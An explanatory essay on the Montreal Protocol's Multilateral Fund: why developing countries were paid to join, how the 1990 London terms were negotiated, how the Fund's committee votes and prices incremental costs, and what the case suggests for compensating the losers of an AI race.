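# The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and the case for compensating the losers of an AI race

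## Why did the ozone treaty need countries that had barely caused the problem?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a treaty signed in September 1987, limits the production and use of man-made chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every state has since joined it, which is rare for a treaty. If current policies hold, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of giving the chemicals up. Those countries had accounted for only about an eighth of world use in 1986, the year before the signing, but negotiators needed them because of how much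 they were likely to use in the future.

### The chemicals and the damage

The best-known ozone-depleting substances are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled hairspray from aerosol cans, filled the foam in mattresses and insulation, and cleaned electronic parts. Halons put out fires in offices, computer centres and power stations. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to handle but allows them to drift intact into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There, ultraviolet light from the sun breaks them apart, freeing chlorine that sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974 and estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer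 2012* (2012), a short history by the United Nations Environment Programme. Ozone filters out ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and smaller harvests. The most common CFCs last 75 to 185 years in the atmosphere and do the same harm wherever they are released.

### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed governments to very little. They promised to take unspecified "appropriate" measures, cooperate in research and exchange information. They also agreed on a procedure for adding protocols with binding duties later. In the same year, scientists reported a severe seasonal thinning of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, though nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause.

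The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on the first day. It covered five CFCs and three halons. Developed countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. They agreed only to freeze their halon consumption. The original text, published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. A country therefore could not meet its target by closing its own factories and importing the same chemicals.

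Article 5 of the Protocol gave developing countries different terms. To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year, either when it joined or later, before 1 January 1999, ten years after the Protocol took effect. An Article 5 country could delay every control measure by ten years, known as the "grace period". During that time it could increase its use, as long as it stayed under 0.3 kilograms per person. Its cuts would then start from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

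The threshold was far below what rich countries consumed. In 1986 the United States consumed 1.47 weighted kilograms per person, Japan 1.11 and the European Economic Community 1.06, against 0.11 in Mexico and 0.08 in Brazil, according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991). Most developing countries with usable figures were well below the threshold, but a few exceeded it. Malta and the United Arab Emirates each used more than a kilogram per person, so they had to follow the rich countries' timetable.

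The concession also weakened the treaty's 50 per cent cut. Producers in developed countries could exceed their production limits by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, mainly to supply Article 5 countries. A producer required to cut output to 50 per cent of its 1986 level could therefore stay at 65 per cent. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, "The net effect is that it will really be only a 35% reduction."

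### Small users with large plans

The world consumed about 1.17 million tonnes of the controlled chemicals in 1986. Developing countries used roughly 141,000 tonnes of that, or 12 per cent, while the United States alone used 28 per cent. These figures come from UNEP, which estimated part of the developing countries' share because some of them, including China, had reported nothing. An error in that estimate would hardly change the conclusion that rich countries had caused most of the problem. If they had been the only countries ever likely to use CFCs in quantity, they could have solved it among themselves.

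The treaty needed developing countries because their use of CFCs was likely to grow. People buy refrigerators, cars and air conditioners as they get richer, and in the 1980s all of these came with CFCs. In *Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kohler, Haaga and Camm (1987) projected each developing country's demand for CFCs in 2000. They measured how car and refrigerator ownership, imports of air-conditioning machinery and the use of CFCs in aerosols varied with national income per person, then combined the pattern with forecasts of population and economic growth.

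The best-known forecast, published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth in 1990, was that India and China alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000) repeats it in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. It can't be tested, because the treaty changed what happened, but a similar warning can be checked against the treaty's own limits. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, by the law student Lori Talbot, reports a warning that CFC production would more than double if China, Brazil, India and Indonesia joined and made full use of their exemption. At the exemption's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, the roughly 2.3 billion people in those countries would have used about 700,000 tonnes a year. The developed countries would have been using a little over 500,000 after halving their consumption. The warning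 is sound when measured against that reduced level. The four countries would have been obeying the treaty while using that much, and would have had no limit if they had stayed out.

### Free riding and leakage

The ozone layer protects everyone, including people whose governments did nothing to save it, so each government does best if it stays outside the treaty and its industries keep using CFCs while the others give them up. Economists call this free riding. If every government does it, the ozone layer is destroyed and all of them are worse off than if they had cooperated. *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, by the economist Scott Barrett, treats such problems as versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest end up with a result that both dislike. No authority can compel governments to contribute the way a government can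 compel its own people. Joining a treaty is voluntary, so a treaty has to be what Barrett calls "self-enforcing", meaning that its members must find it worth their while to join and to stay.

Leakage is worse than free riding because it undoes some of the cuts that treaty members make. When members restrict an industry, producers elsewhere gain a cost advantage and expand, so pollution outside the treaty rises. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes this for carbon-intensive industries and names fear of it as one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Likewise, if American and European CFC factories closed while new ones opened in countries that had not signed the ozone treaty, the chemicals would still reach the stratosphere. To counter leakage, the negotiators banned trade in the controlled chemicals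 with states outside the treaty, but the ban put less pressure on countries that could make their own.

### Why ten extra years were not enough

China did not sign the treaty at the Montreal conference, and India did not attend. At the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, only seven of the 31 member countries present were developing countries: Egypt, Kenya, Malta, Mexico, Nigeria, Singapore and Uganda. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia sent observers, according to the attendance list in UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. By DeSombre's count, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined by the time of the London negotiations on a stronger treaty.

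A country outside the treaty could already use as much CFC as it liked, with no deadline. If it joined, it could keep using CFCs for ten years, under a ceiling, but would then have to stop increasing its use and start cutting. The grace period therefore offered nothing new except secure access to imports, which mattered little to a country with its own factories.

The long-run terms also looked unfair. After meeting its 50 per cent target, the United States would still use about 0.73 kilograms per person. An Article 5 country that later made the same cut could use at most 0.15 kilograms per person, about a fifth as much. The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989) reports that Liu Ming-pu, a senior Chinese environmental official, asked for a "more equitable formula" for the third world's limits and for help in adopting alternatives.

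Replacing CFCs would also be expensive. China and India had invested heavily in CFC technology as part of their modernisation. Talbot notes that a common CFC refrigerant cost about 50 cents a pound in 1987, while a leading replacement was expected to cost $3, before the cost of new equipment. Delay would reduce this expense only if replacements became cheaper in the meantime. In the 1987 text, members undertook to "facilitate" access to safe alternatives and the provision of aid, credits and subsidies. But the text didn't specify how much money would be provided or who would pay, and it set up no body to handle the money. DeSombre attributes the failure of the grace period to this vagueness.

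The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China and India had publicly warned they would not sign unless the developed countries, which they blamed for most of the damage, paid much of their costs. Together the two countries had about 40 per cent of the world's population. Such a threat is partly a bargaining position, since a government that expects to be paid has good reason to hold out. Still, the projections made it risky to assume that China and India were bluffing.

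### Paying countries to join

China and India wanted what economists call a side payment: a transfer to get a state to join, or keep to, an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that switching away from CFCs would cost a country $100 million and bring its own people $40 million in benefits. It will not switch on its own. But if the switch is worth $300 million to everyone else, any payment between $60 million and $300 million leaves both sides better off. Such a payment is possible whenever cooperation produces an overall gain. Barrett cautions that rich countries can free ride on each other's contributions just as they can on each other's cuts, so a side payment replaces the problem of getting poor countries to join with the problem of getting rich ones to pay.

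A payment can also buy participation, which means joining a treaty, or compliance, which means doing what the treaty requires after joining. The Kyoto Protocol had trouble with both. The United States never became a party, and Canada joined with a promise to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level but by 2005 was some 30 per cent above that target, as Barrett points out. Even full participation and compliance may achieve little if the treaty requires nothing. The ozone treaty's own terms created a version of this problem, because an Article 5 country could join, increase its use of CFCs for ten years and be in perfect compliance throughout. The number of signatures would therefore be a poor guide to the state of the ozone layer until the grace period ended.

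### Why the case comes up in debates about AI

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build artificial intelligence that gives a large and lasting advantage. People who fear that such a race would lead developers to neglect safety have proposed agreements to stop or slow it. Any such agreement would have losers, including states or companies that gave up a chance to win and countries that never had one and could end up dependent on those that did. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to develop advanced AI, includes a mechanism for sharing the benefits with states that a race would sideline. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering access to safe AI as a reward for accepting regulation or limits on military uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the ozone treaty's financial assistance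 and technology transfer as a possible model, but warns that AI moves faster and has more immediate competitive stakes.

Free riding and leakage both have counterparts in an AI race, since a country that holds back may hand the lead to one that does not. But while an accountant can work out what it costs a refrigerator factory to give up CFCs, a state that gives up the lead in AI may suffer a loss of position, meaning the harm of becoming weaker than a rival, whatever happens to its income. The ozone payments also went to poor countries, whereas the states whose restraint would matter most in AI are among the richest in the world. Whether any payment could persuade such a state to stop, slow down or accept second place is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how much of the ozone treaty's success was due to the money.

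## What did developing countries demand in 1990, and what were they given?

India and China wanted money on top of existing aid, technology on fair terms, and a treaty that would not hold them to their cuts if the help did not arrive. When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen it, they agreed to create a fund and made a qualified promise about technology, but gave developing countries only limited relief from their cuts if the help fell short.

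### From Montreal to London

The limits set in 1987 soon looked too weak. By 1990 scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the atmosphere contained about 3.6 parts per billion of chlorine, roughly twice as much as when the hole first appeared. In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, the lawyer Gallagher (1992) cites forecasts that chlorine would reach 6.1 parts per billion by the middle of the 21st century under the 1987 limits, but would peak at about 4.0 before or soon after 2000 under the stronger limits that the members adopted in London.

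Rich countries therefore wanted to abolish CFCs rather than halve them. This made joining more expensive for developing countries, since they would eventually have to give up CFCs completely.

China's environment commissioner had proposed a global fund in 1989, at an earlier conference in London. Industrial countries would pay for all of it and supply the costlier substitutes "free of charge", according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). At the Helsinki meeting that May, the largest potential donors (the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany) argued that existing aid programmes and institutions could do the job, and Britain dismissed a global fund as a "rather simplistic idea", as Gallagher recounts. The members still set up a working group on finance, which first met in Nairobi in August, according to UNEP's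 *Final Report* (1989).

### Two proposals for a fund

By March 1990 the working group had two rival proposals. China and the Group of 77 had written one with Finland and the Netherlands, which would both have to pay. The Group of 77 was the main alliance of developing countries at the United Nations. Britain, which now accepted that some new mechanism was necessary, had written the other. Both proposals appear in UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990). The table compares them with what the members adopted in June.

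| | China, Group of 77, Finland and the Netherlands | Britain | Outcome in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs covered | Technology transfer and all incremental costs | Agreed costs, with a "safety net" where other aid falls short | All agreed incremental costs |
| Who pays | Developed members, as an obligation | All members | Members outside Article 5; others may volunteer |
| Each payer's share | In proportion to its use of the chemicals in 1986 | In proportion to its UN dues | UN dues, with a ceiling of 25 per cent |
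| Who runs it | A balanced committee and the treaty's secretariat | The World Bank, under policies set by the members | A balanced committee, with the World Bank managing investments under it |
| Role of the recipient's government | The money passes through it | It cooperates in arranging the money | It must consent |

The formula for sharing the cost mattered most to the United States. The country accounted for about a third of developed countries' use of ozone-depleting substances in 1986, so a formula based on use would have charged it about a third of the cost. The formula based on UN dues also made small donors of Malta and the United Arab Emirates, whose heavy use disqualified them from Article 5. Malta owed $6,276 a year and the United Arab Emirates owed $119,253.

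### Why India and China held out

India objected on grounds of fairness. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, a master's report in economics, quotes a former Indian environment official who thought it grossly unfair to make poor countries "spend money to solve problems created by other countries". Pfluger describes India's practical worries. Two-thirds of its users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government did not know how to find them all. It also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes, particularly substitutes that India would have to replace again within a few decades. China was more concerned with keeping its exports competitive and saw foreign technology as a way to modernise its factories.

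Nobody knew what switching away from CFCs would cost. Consultants told the working group that it would cost India $1.2 billion by 2010, in 1990 dollars. If India kept using CFCs to refill old equipment, the cost would fall to $120 million, but India would then face costs of about $140 million a year after 2010. The estimate assumed that substitutes would use more energy, which was uncertain, and left out possible savings from recycling. For all developing countries together, Gallagher reports a range of $2 billion to $10 billion or more over 10 to 18 years. Potential donors asked for more studies before they would commit. Many developing countries suspected a delaying tactic, and UNEP's Executive Director, Mostafa Tolba, warned that incomplete figures were no excuse for failing to decide on a fund.

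Technology was harder to promise than money because private companies owned much of it. Tolba explained in March that companies had patented some of the new technologies in only a few countries. Manufacturers elsewhere could legally use them, but needed know-how that only the patent owner had. The head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, believed governments could do little about this beyond persuading companies and offering them incentives.

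### The American objection

In March every delegation accepted that the money should be additional to existing aid. At the next session, in May, one delegation said the money should come from the World Bank's existing resources and that donors should not have to provide anything more. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) does not name the country, but Gallagher identifies it as the United States. China and the Group of 77 members present expressed "deep dismay", and every other delegation that spoke on the issue supported additional money. The World Bank's own representative said the Bank could take responsibility for the programme only if it received additional funding.

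The sum was small for the United States, whose share of the first budget came to $13.3 million a year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Gallagher concludes that the Americans were more worried about setting a precedent for larger and more expensive environmental problems. They had reason to worry, because Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, opened the London meeting by calling for a climate convention by 1992, and many delegations hoped the ozone deal would prepare the way for one. A government that had agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs for ozone would find it harder to refuse to do the same for coal and oil.

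The United States gave way shortly before the meeting. Gallagher cites a New Scientist headline of 23 June that it had agreed to extra funds. The amendment the members adopted six days later contains two passages that set ozone apart from other problems. The preamble describes the money needed as "predictable" and the problem as "scientifically established", which Gallagher reads as an attempt to set criteria that global warming would arguably fail. The last paragraph of Article 10 states that the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. That paragraph is not in the text Tolba proposed in late May, printed in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), so the negotiators must have added it in the last few weeks.

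The representative of "a major potential contributor" made the same point in London. He said his country would support the programme if it created no new bureaucracy and relied on the World Bank for investments, but that nobody should treat it as a precedent. UNEP does not name him, though his conditions closely match the American position.

The wording gave the United States a legal reservation, and everyone else gave up almost nothing. Other governments could still cite the Fund as an example. At the members' next meeting, in Nairobi in June 1991, Malaysia's delegate called the Fund "precedent-setting" and a possible model for the future.

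### A first budget with a third held back

The terms adopted in London set the Fund's first budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, a sum that "could be raised by up to $80 million" as more countries joined. Accounts of the Fund usually describe the budget as rising to $240 million, which was the maximum. The terms do not mention China or India, but Gallagher writes that it was clear from the negotiations that the extra money depended on those two countries joining. Thatcher similarly pledged that Britain would give at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

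In Tieszen's account, the condition came from China and India, which refused to ratify without a commitment to raise the Fund to $240 million. The two accounts are compatible, since the donors did not want to pay for countries that stayed out, and China and India did not want to join before they knew there would be enough money. Reserving a sum for China and India addressed both concerns.

China joined in June 1991, which released half of the reserve. Members meeting in Nairobi that month added $20 million to each of the budgets for 1992 and 1993, raising the three-year total to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). Britain's environment minister gave Parliament the same figure a few days later (Hansard, 1991). The other $40 million remained in reserve, and Gallagher says it was meant for India.

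A consultant's study for UNEP had estimated that a global fund would need $240 million to $300 million in its first three years. The guaranteed $160 million was at least a third short of that, and even the $240 million ceiling would only have matched the bottom of the range.

### The clauses on money and technology

UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* rewrote Article 10 to require members to establish a financial mechanism that includes the Multilateral Fund. Contributions must be additional to other aid, and the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries, meaning the extra costs of switching away from controlled chemicals that the Fund's committee accepts. Developing countries had asked for "all" incremental costs, while Britain had proposed covering only "agreed" ones. The final text included both words, so donors had a say in which costs counted but could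 not refuse to pay an entire category of cost once they had accepted it.

Control of the Fund was a clearer success for developing countries. The members set its overall policies, and an Executive Committee of 14, half of them from Article 5 countries, approves its spending under voting rules that prevent either half from overruling the other. The World Bank, UNEP and the United Nations Development Programme carry out the work. The Fund can give grants or, where appropriate, cheap loans, and also finances studies, training and the exchange of information. Donors could give up to 20 per cent of their contributions as bilateral aid if it served the treaty's purposes.

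Article 10A, on technology, requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes, and the technology related to them, reach Article 5 countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This was firmer than the 1987 promise to "facilitate" access, but far from the free supply that China had asked for. The article sets no price and places the duty on governments, not on the companies that owned the technology. One developing country's delegate complained in London that rich countries could write laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology.

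The Fund partly made up for this weakness. The list of costs it could cover included patents, designs and the extra cost of royalties, so a manufacturer in a developing country could buy a licence with the Fund's money if the technology's owner was willing to sell. Article 10A did not help much if the owner refused.

### If the money did not come

The donors had agreed a budget only for 1991 to 1993, a limit that one government outside the treaty pointed out in London. The cuts would be permanent, so a country might join, close its CFC factories and then find that the donors had lost interest. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break its promise and have reason to.

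Tolba's draft of May 1990 would have made developing countries' obligation to make the cuts "subject to" financial assistance and the transfer of technology. If the help did not come, they would not have to comply. The members adopted a softer version, Article 5(5), which keeps the obligations in place but states that these countries' capacity to meet them, and their carrying them out, "will depend upon" effective help.

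In place of an automatic release, the amendment gives an Article 5 country a procedure:

1. The country takes "all practicable steps" to comply and finds that it cannot, because other members have not provided enough money or technology.
2. It notifies the treaty's secretariat in writing, at any time, and the secretariat passes the notice to all members.
3. The members consider the case at their next meeting. They must take into account that compliance depends on help, and then decide on "appropriate action".
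4. Until that meeting, nobody may start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country. The members can extend this protection.

These paragraphs guarantee a country that complains of inadequate help protection from the non-compliance procedure only until the next meeting. What happens afterwards depends on a decision that needs support from both donors and recipients, so neither the country nor the donors could settle the complaint on their own. Gallagher summarises the paragraphs more broadly, as exempting a country whenever its failure is due to inadequate help.

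The timing probably protected developing countries more than the procedure did. The Fund would start paying in 1991, while the ten-year grace period delayed their first limits on CFCs until 1999. The amendment also required the members to review by 1995 whether the money and technology were arriving, and allowed them to revise developing countries' timetable if necessary. Before making any cuts, developing countries would therefore have several years to see whether the donors paid. The donors risked paying first and seeing no cuts later, but they could limit their losses by setting the budget three years at a time.

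### What each side gained and gave up

The members adopted the package by consensus on 29 June 1990. Pfluger writes that China and India signed that month, but UNEP records only that their delegates would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and the new one met many of their concerns. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and could not take effect before 1992, so the members avoided the delay by creating an interim Fund through a separate decision. It began work in January 1991.

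The rich countries gained a much stronger treaty, under which they would phase out CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and most uses of halons by 2000, and methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, by 2005. Article 5 countries would follow ten years later. In exchange, the rich countries accepted a duty to pay regularly and gave recipients half the seats on the committee that would spend the money. The United States dropped its opposition to new funding and got its no-precedent clause.

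Developing countries that accepted the amendment gave up the right to keep using CFCs indefinitely. The 1987 treaty would eventually have halved their use, but the amendment required them to stop completely. This also ended the unequal limits per person they had complained about, since every country's limit would fall to zero. They gained the Fund and a share in running it, but did not get free technology or an automatic release from their obligations. China and India had secured these terms but were not yet bound by them, so they could wait to see whether the donors would pay.

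## How does the Fund decide whom to pay, and how much?

The Fund pays only Article 5 countries that comply with the Protocol. In its early years it mostly paid for one factory at a time, covering the extra cost of switching to a safer chemical if the cost per kilogram of the old chemical phased out was low enough. It now mainly pays in instalments for verified national cuts. It has also paid chemical companies to close their plants, for sums that donors and recipients negotiated.

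### From a donor's treasury to a factory

Every three years the treaty's members set the Fund's budget, called its replenishment. According to the Multilateral Fund, a panel of technical and economic experts first estimates what developing countries will need in order to comply. The budget for 2024–26 is $965 million, about six times the first one.

The members base each donor's share on the UN's scale of assessments, a table of percentages that depends mainly on national income. Article 5 countries owe the Fund nothing, so the members raise the donors' percentages to total 100, within the 25 per cent ceiling agreed in London.

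Apart from the fifth of its contribution that a donor may spend on its own projects in developing countries, the money follows this route:

1. A government that wants support draws up a country programme. It lists who makes and uses the chemicals, the relevant laws, and a plan with a timetable and budget.
2. An implementing agency, meaning an international body that oversees projects for the Fund, helps the government prepare a proposal. The Fund's secretariat in Montreal checks the costs.
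3. The Executive Committee approves the proposal and releases the money to the agency. The World Bank holds its share in a trust fund, under an agreement with the Committee that took effect in July 1991, as the World Bank's *Fourth Montreal Protocol Ozone Depleting Substances Phase Out Project* sets out.
4. The agency makes a grant to the country, which must have consented to the project.
5. A company or public body carries out the work. In the Bank's grant agreement with India, the World Bank's *Second Montreal Protocol Ozone Depleting Substances Project*, the term for it is a "Beneficiary".

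Under the early rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the agencies could approve on their own any project that cost less than $500,000 and fell within a work programme the Committee had accepted. Larger projects went to the Committee for approval.

The rules also divided the work among three agencies. The World Bank managed investments, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) handled feasibility studies and technical assistance, and UNEP promoted the treaty and gathered information. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) joined later. By July 2025 the Committee had approved $1.23 billion for the World Bank's projects, $986 million for UNIDO's, $969 million for UNDP's and $465 million for UNEP's, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral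 Fund* (2025). The agencies' fees for their services made up a little over a tenth of the $4.28 billion the Committee had approved since 1991.

By June 2026 the total had reached $4.5 billion, for projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. In July the Fund announced that the World Meteorological Organization would join the agencies, to run pilot projects that monitor the air for banned chemicals. Nearly all earlier funding had been grants, but the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) also describes two projects, together worth about $44 million, in which borrowers repay the money so that the Fund can lend it again.

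### Two halves with equal votes

Donor and recipient countries each choose half of the Executive Committee's 14 members, and the two groups take turns chairing it for a year. The Committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group.

When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each half. The two-thirds rule alone would let either the seven donors or the seven developing countries win with only three votes from the other half. The second condition, usually called the double majority, prevents this, so any four members of either half can defeat a proposal by voting against it.

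On the Fund's committee, a poor country's vote counts as much as an American one, which was unusual in aid. When a government gives aid directly, it decides what to support. At the World Bank, a country's voting power depends mainly on its shareholding, so rich countries have most of the influence. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank, lists the Bank as only an observer in the Fund's governance. The Bank therefore carries out the committee's decisions.

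Recipients also help write the rules that decide their own grants. China and India, two of the largest claimants, have both held seats on the Committee. Donors are protected because they have a veto too, and because no Committee vote can force a government to pay its contribution.

### What counts as an agreed incremental cost

For a factory, the calculation is:

**incremental cost = capital cost of conversion + extra operating cost for a limited time − savings**

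The capital cost covers new or altered equipment. Operating costs rise when the substitute chemical or the parts that work with it are more expensive. The Fund pays this increase only for a transition period, after which the company must bear it or pass it on to its customers. If the switch saves money, for example because the new refrigerant is cheaper, the Fund subtracts the saving. Once the Committee accepts the resulting figure, it becomes the "agreed" incremental cost.

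The members adopted an indicative list of eligible costs in London in 1990. The Committee can add to it. The main items are:

- **For companies that make the chemicals:** converting a plant or building a new one for substitutes, patents and royalties, retraining, research to adapt technology to local conditions, and the cost of retiring a plant early or leaving it idle.
- **For companies that use the chemicals in manufacturing:** converting equipment and factories, patents and royalties, retraining, research and development, and more expensive raw materials.
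- **For owners of finished equipment:** modifying or replacing it early, recovering and recycling the chemicals, and technical assistance to reduce leaks.

Under the rules, the Committee should fund the cheapest effective option, but it should also consider the country's industrial strategy and how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues". A government could therefore argue for a more expensive option that kept a factory open.

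In principle, the method compares the same factory with the old chemical and with the new one, and ignores any other changes. An upgrade does not count, even if the company makes it during the conversion. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) records how the Committee applies this to refrigerators and air conditioners, whose components should stay largely the same or improve only as much as the conversion requires. This is hard to judge because new equipment is often better than the equipment it replaces.

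The Fund also reduces a grant in proportion to the share of the company owned in rich countries, since it exists to help developing countries, not multinational firms. It makes a similar deduction for goods that a factory exports to rich countries. Plants built after a cut-off date, originally in 1995, do not qualify.

### The price of a kilogram

To compare projects, the secretariat divides the incremental cost by the kilograms of the chemical that the factory will stop using each year. Under the early rules, it weighted the kilograms by the chemical's power to destroy ozone. At $10 per kilogram, a single payment of $10 ends a kilogram of use every year from then on.

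The Committee sets ceilings on this figure, called cost-effectiveness thresholds. The latest ones apply to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. The Committee began discussing how to pay for the reductions in 2017 and agreed on the following limits in December 2024, UNEP reports.

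| What the factory makes | Ceiling on total cost, per kg | Limit on extra operating cost, per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigerators | $16.50 | $5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioners | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

Small factories spread the cost of new equipment over fewer kilograms, so the Fund pays them more per kilogram. The ceiling is 32 per cent higher for small refrigeration and air-conditioning companies and 40 per cent higher for small foam companies. A company that belongs even partly to a multinational does not count as small, whatever its size.

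The following example uses invented figures. A factory fills domestic refrigerators with 40 tonnes of an HFC each year. It wants to switch to isobutane, which does much less harm to the climate but is flammable, and it asks the Fund for $690,000.

| Item | Company's request | Eligible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filling equipment, gas detectors and ventilation | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| A longer assembly line | $150,000 | $0 |
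| Training and trials | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| More expensive parts, for one year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Savings on refrigerant, for one year | $0 | −$40,000 |
| **Total** | **$690,000** | **$500,000** |

The Fund excludes the longer assembly line because it is an upgrade, and the company had left its savings out of the request. The eligible cost of $500,000, divided by 40,000 kilograms, is $12.50 per kilogram, under the ceiling of $13.76. The net operating cost of $80,000 comes to $2 per kilogram, also within the limit. The original request would have failed because it came to $17.25 per kilogram. If a company in a rich country owned a fifth of the factory, the grant would fall to $400,000.

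In 2012 the Fund approved $73 million for China, mainly to reduce the use of HCFC-141b in making polyurethane foam. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are early substitutes for CFCs that still damage the ozone layer, but less than CFCs do. The target was a cut of at least 14,000 tonnes by 2015, according to the World Bank's *China gets funding support to phase out HCFC* (2012). The Fund therefore paid at most about $5.20 per kilogram, since the grant also covered training, policy work and early steps to reduce production. This is below the current $9 ceiling for foam, but the comparison is rough because the Committee set that ceiling later and for different chemicals.

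Many Article 5 countries have no factories that use the chemicals and need them only to repair refrigerators and air conditioners. Calculating a payment for each workshop would not be worth the expense, so the Committee offers these countries a fixed sum for a 10 per cent cut in HFCs, from $135,000 for countries that use less than 15 tonnes a year in repairs to $360,000 for those that use 300 to 360 tonnes. The money pays for tools, recycling, and training for technicians and customs officers. A country still has to show that it needs the full amount.

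### From single projects to national agreements

When the Fund paid one factory at a time, it could convert one company while its competitors expanded, so a country's total use of ozone-depleting substances might keep rising even if every project succeeded. This weakness was most obvious in China, where use grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, according to the World Bank (2014). The approach gave the government no control over total production or use, and the Bank found it slow and expensive.

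From 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government planned for whole sectors instead, beginning with halons. In each sector, companies bid every year, stating how much of the chemicals they would give up and at what cost. Those that asked for the least money per kilogram won contracts, and the Bank released money according to results.

Bidding also helped to limit exaggerated claims. Because the Fund pays incremental cost, a company has a reason to exaggerate its costs, which it knows better than the Committee does. A ceiling stops only the most expensive claims, but a company that bids too high may lose the contract to a competitor.

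The Committee adopted similar terms for whole countries. In a multi-year agreement, a government accepts a falling limit on national consumption or production, and the Committee sets out a schedule of payments. In an agreement on HCFCs published by UNIDO, the country accepts independent checks that its factories have converted and that it has stayed within each year's limit. The Committee will not release an instalment unless the country has met the agreement's conditions at least eight weeks before the relevant meeting.

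The standard agreements also allow the Committee to reduce a country's grant by a fixed amount for every kilogram over its limit. If the rate were $10 per kilogram, a country that exceeded its limit by 50 tonnes could lose $500,000. This penalty can only reduce money that the Fund has promised but not yet paid, so it weakens as the last instalment approaches.

Checking also costs money, so the Committee required it for only a sample of small countries. UNEP reports that the Committee decided in 2010 that a fifth of the countries using 360 tonnes of HCFCs or less would be selected for verification each year.

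These agreements moved some of the risk from donors to recipients. Previously, the Fund could pay for a factory's new equipment without any guarantee that national use would fall. Under an agreement, a government that let other companies expand could lose its next payment. Current HFC plans also require a country to promise to meet at least the first 10 per cent cut without asking for more money. By mid-2025, phase-out plans accounted for about $1.36 billion, or nearly a third of all the money the Committee had approved since 1991.

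### Paying CFC producers to close

A refrigerator factory can switch refrigerants and keep making refrigerators, while a CFC plant loses its product. The plant's owners may be able to make something else, but their main cost is the profit they would have earned by staying open, which has to be estimated because no invoice records it.

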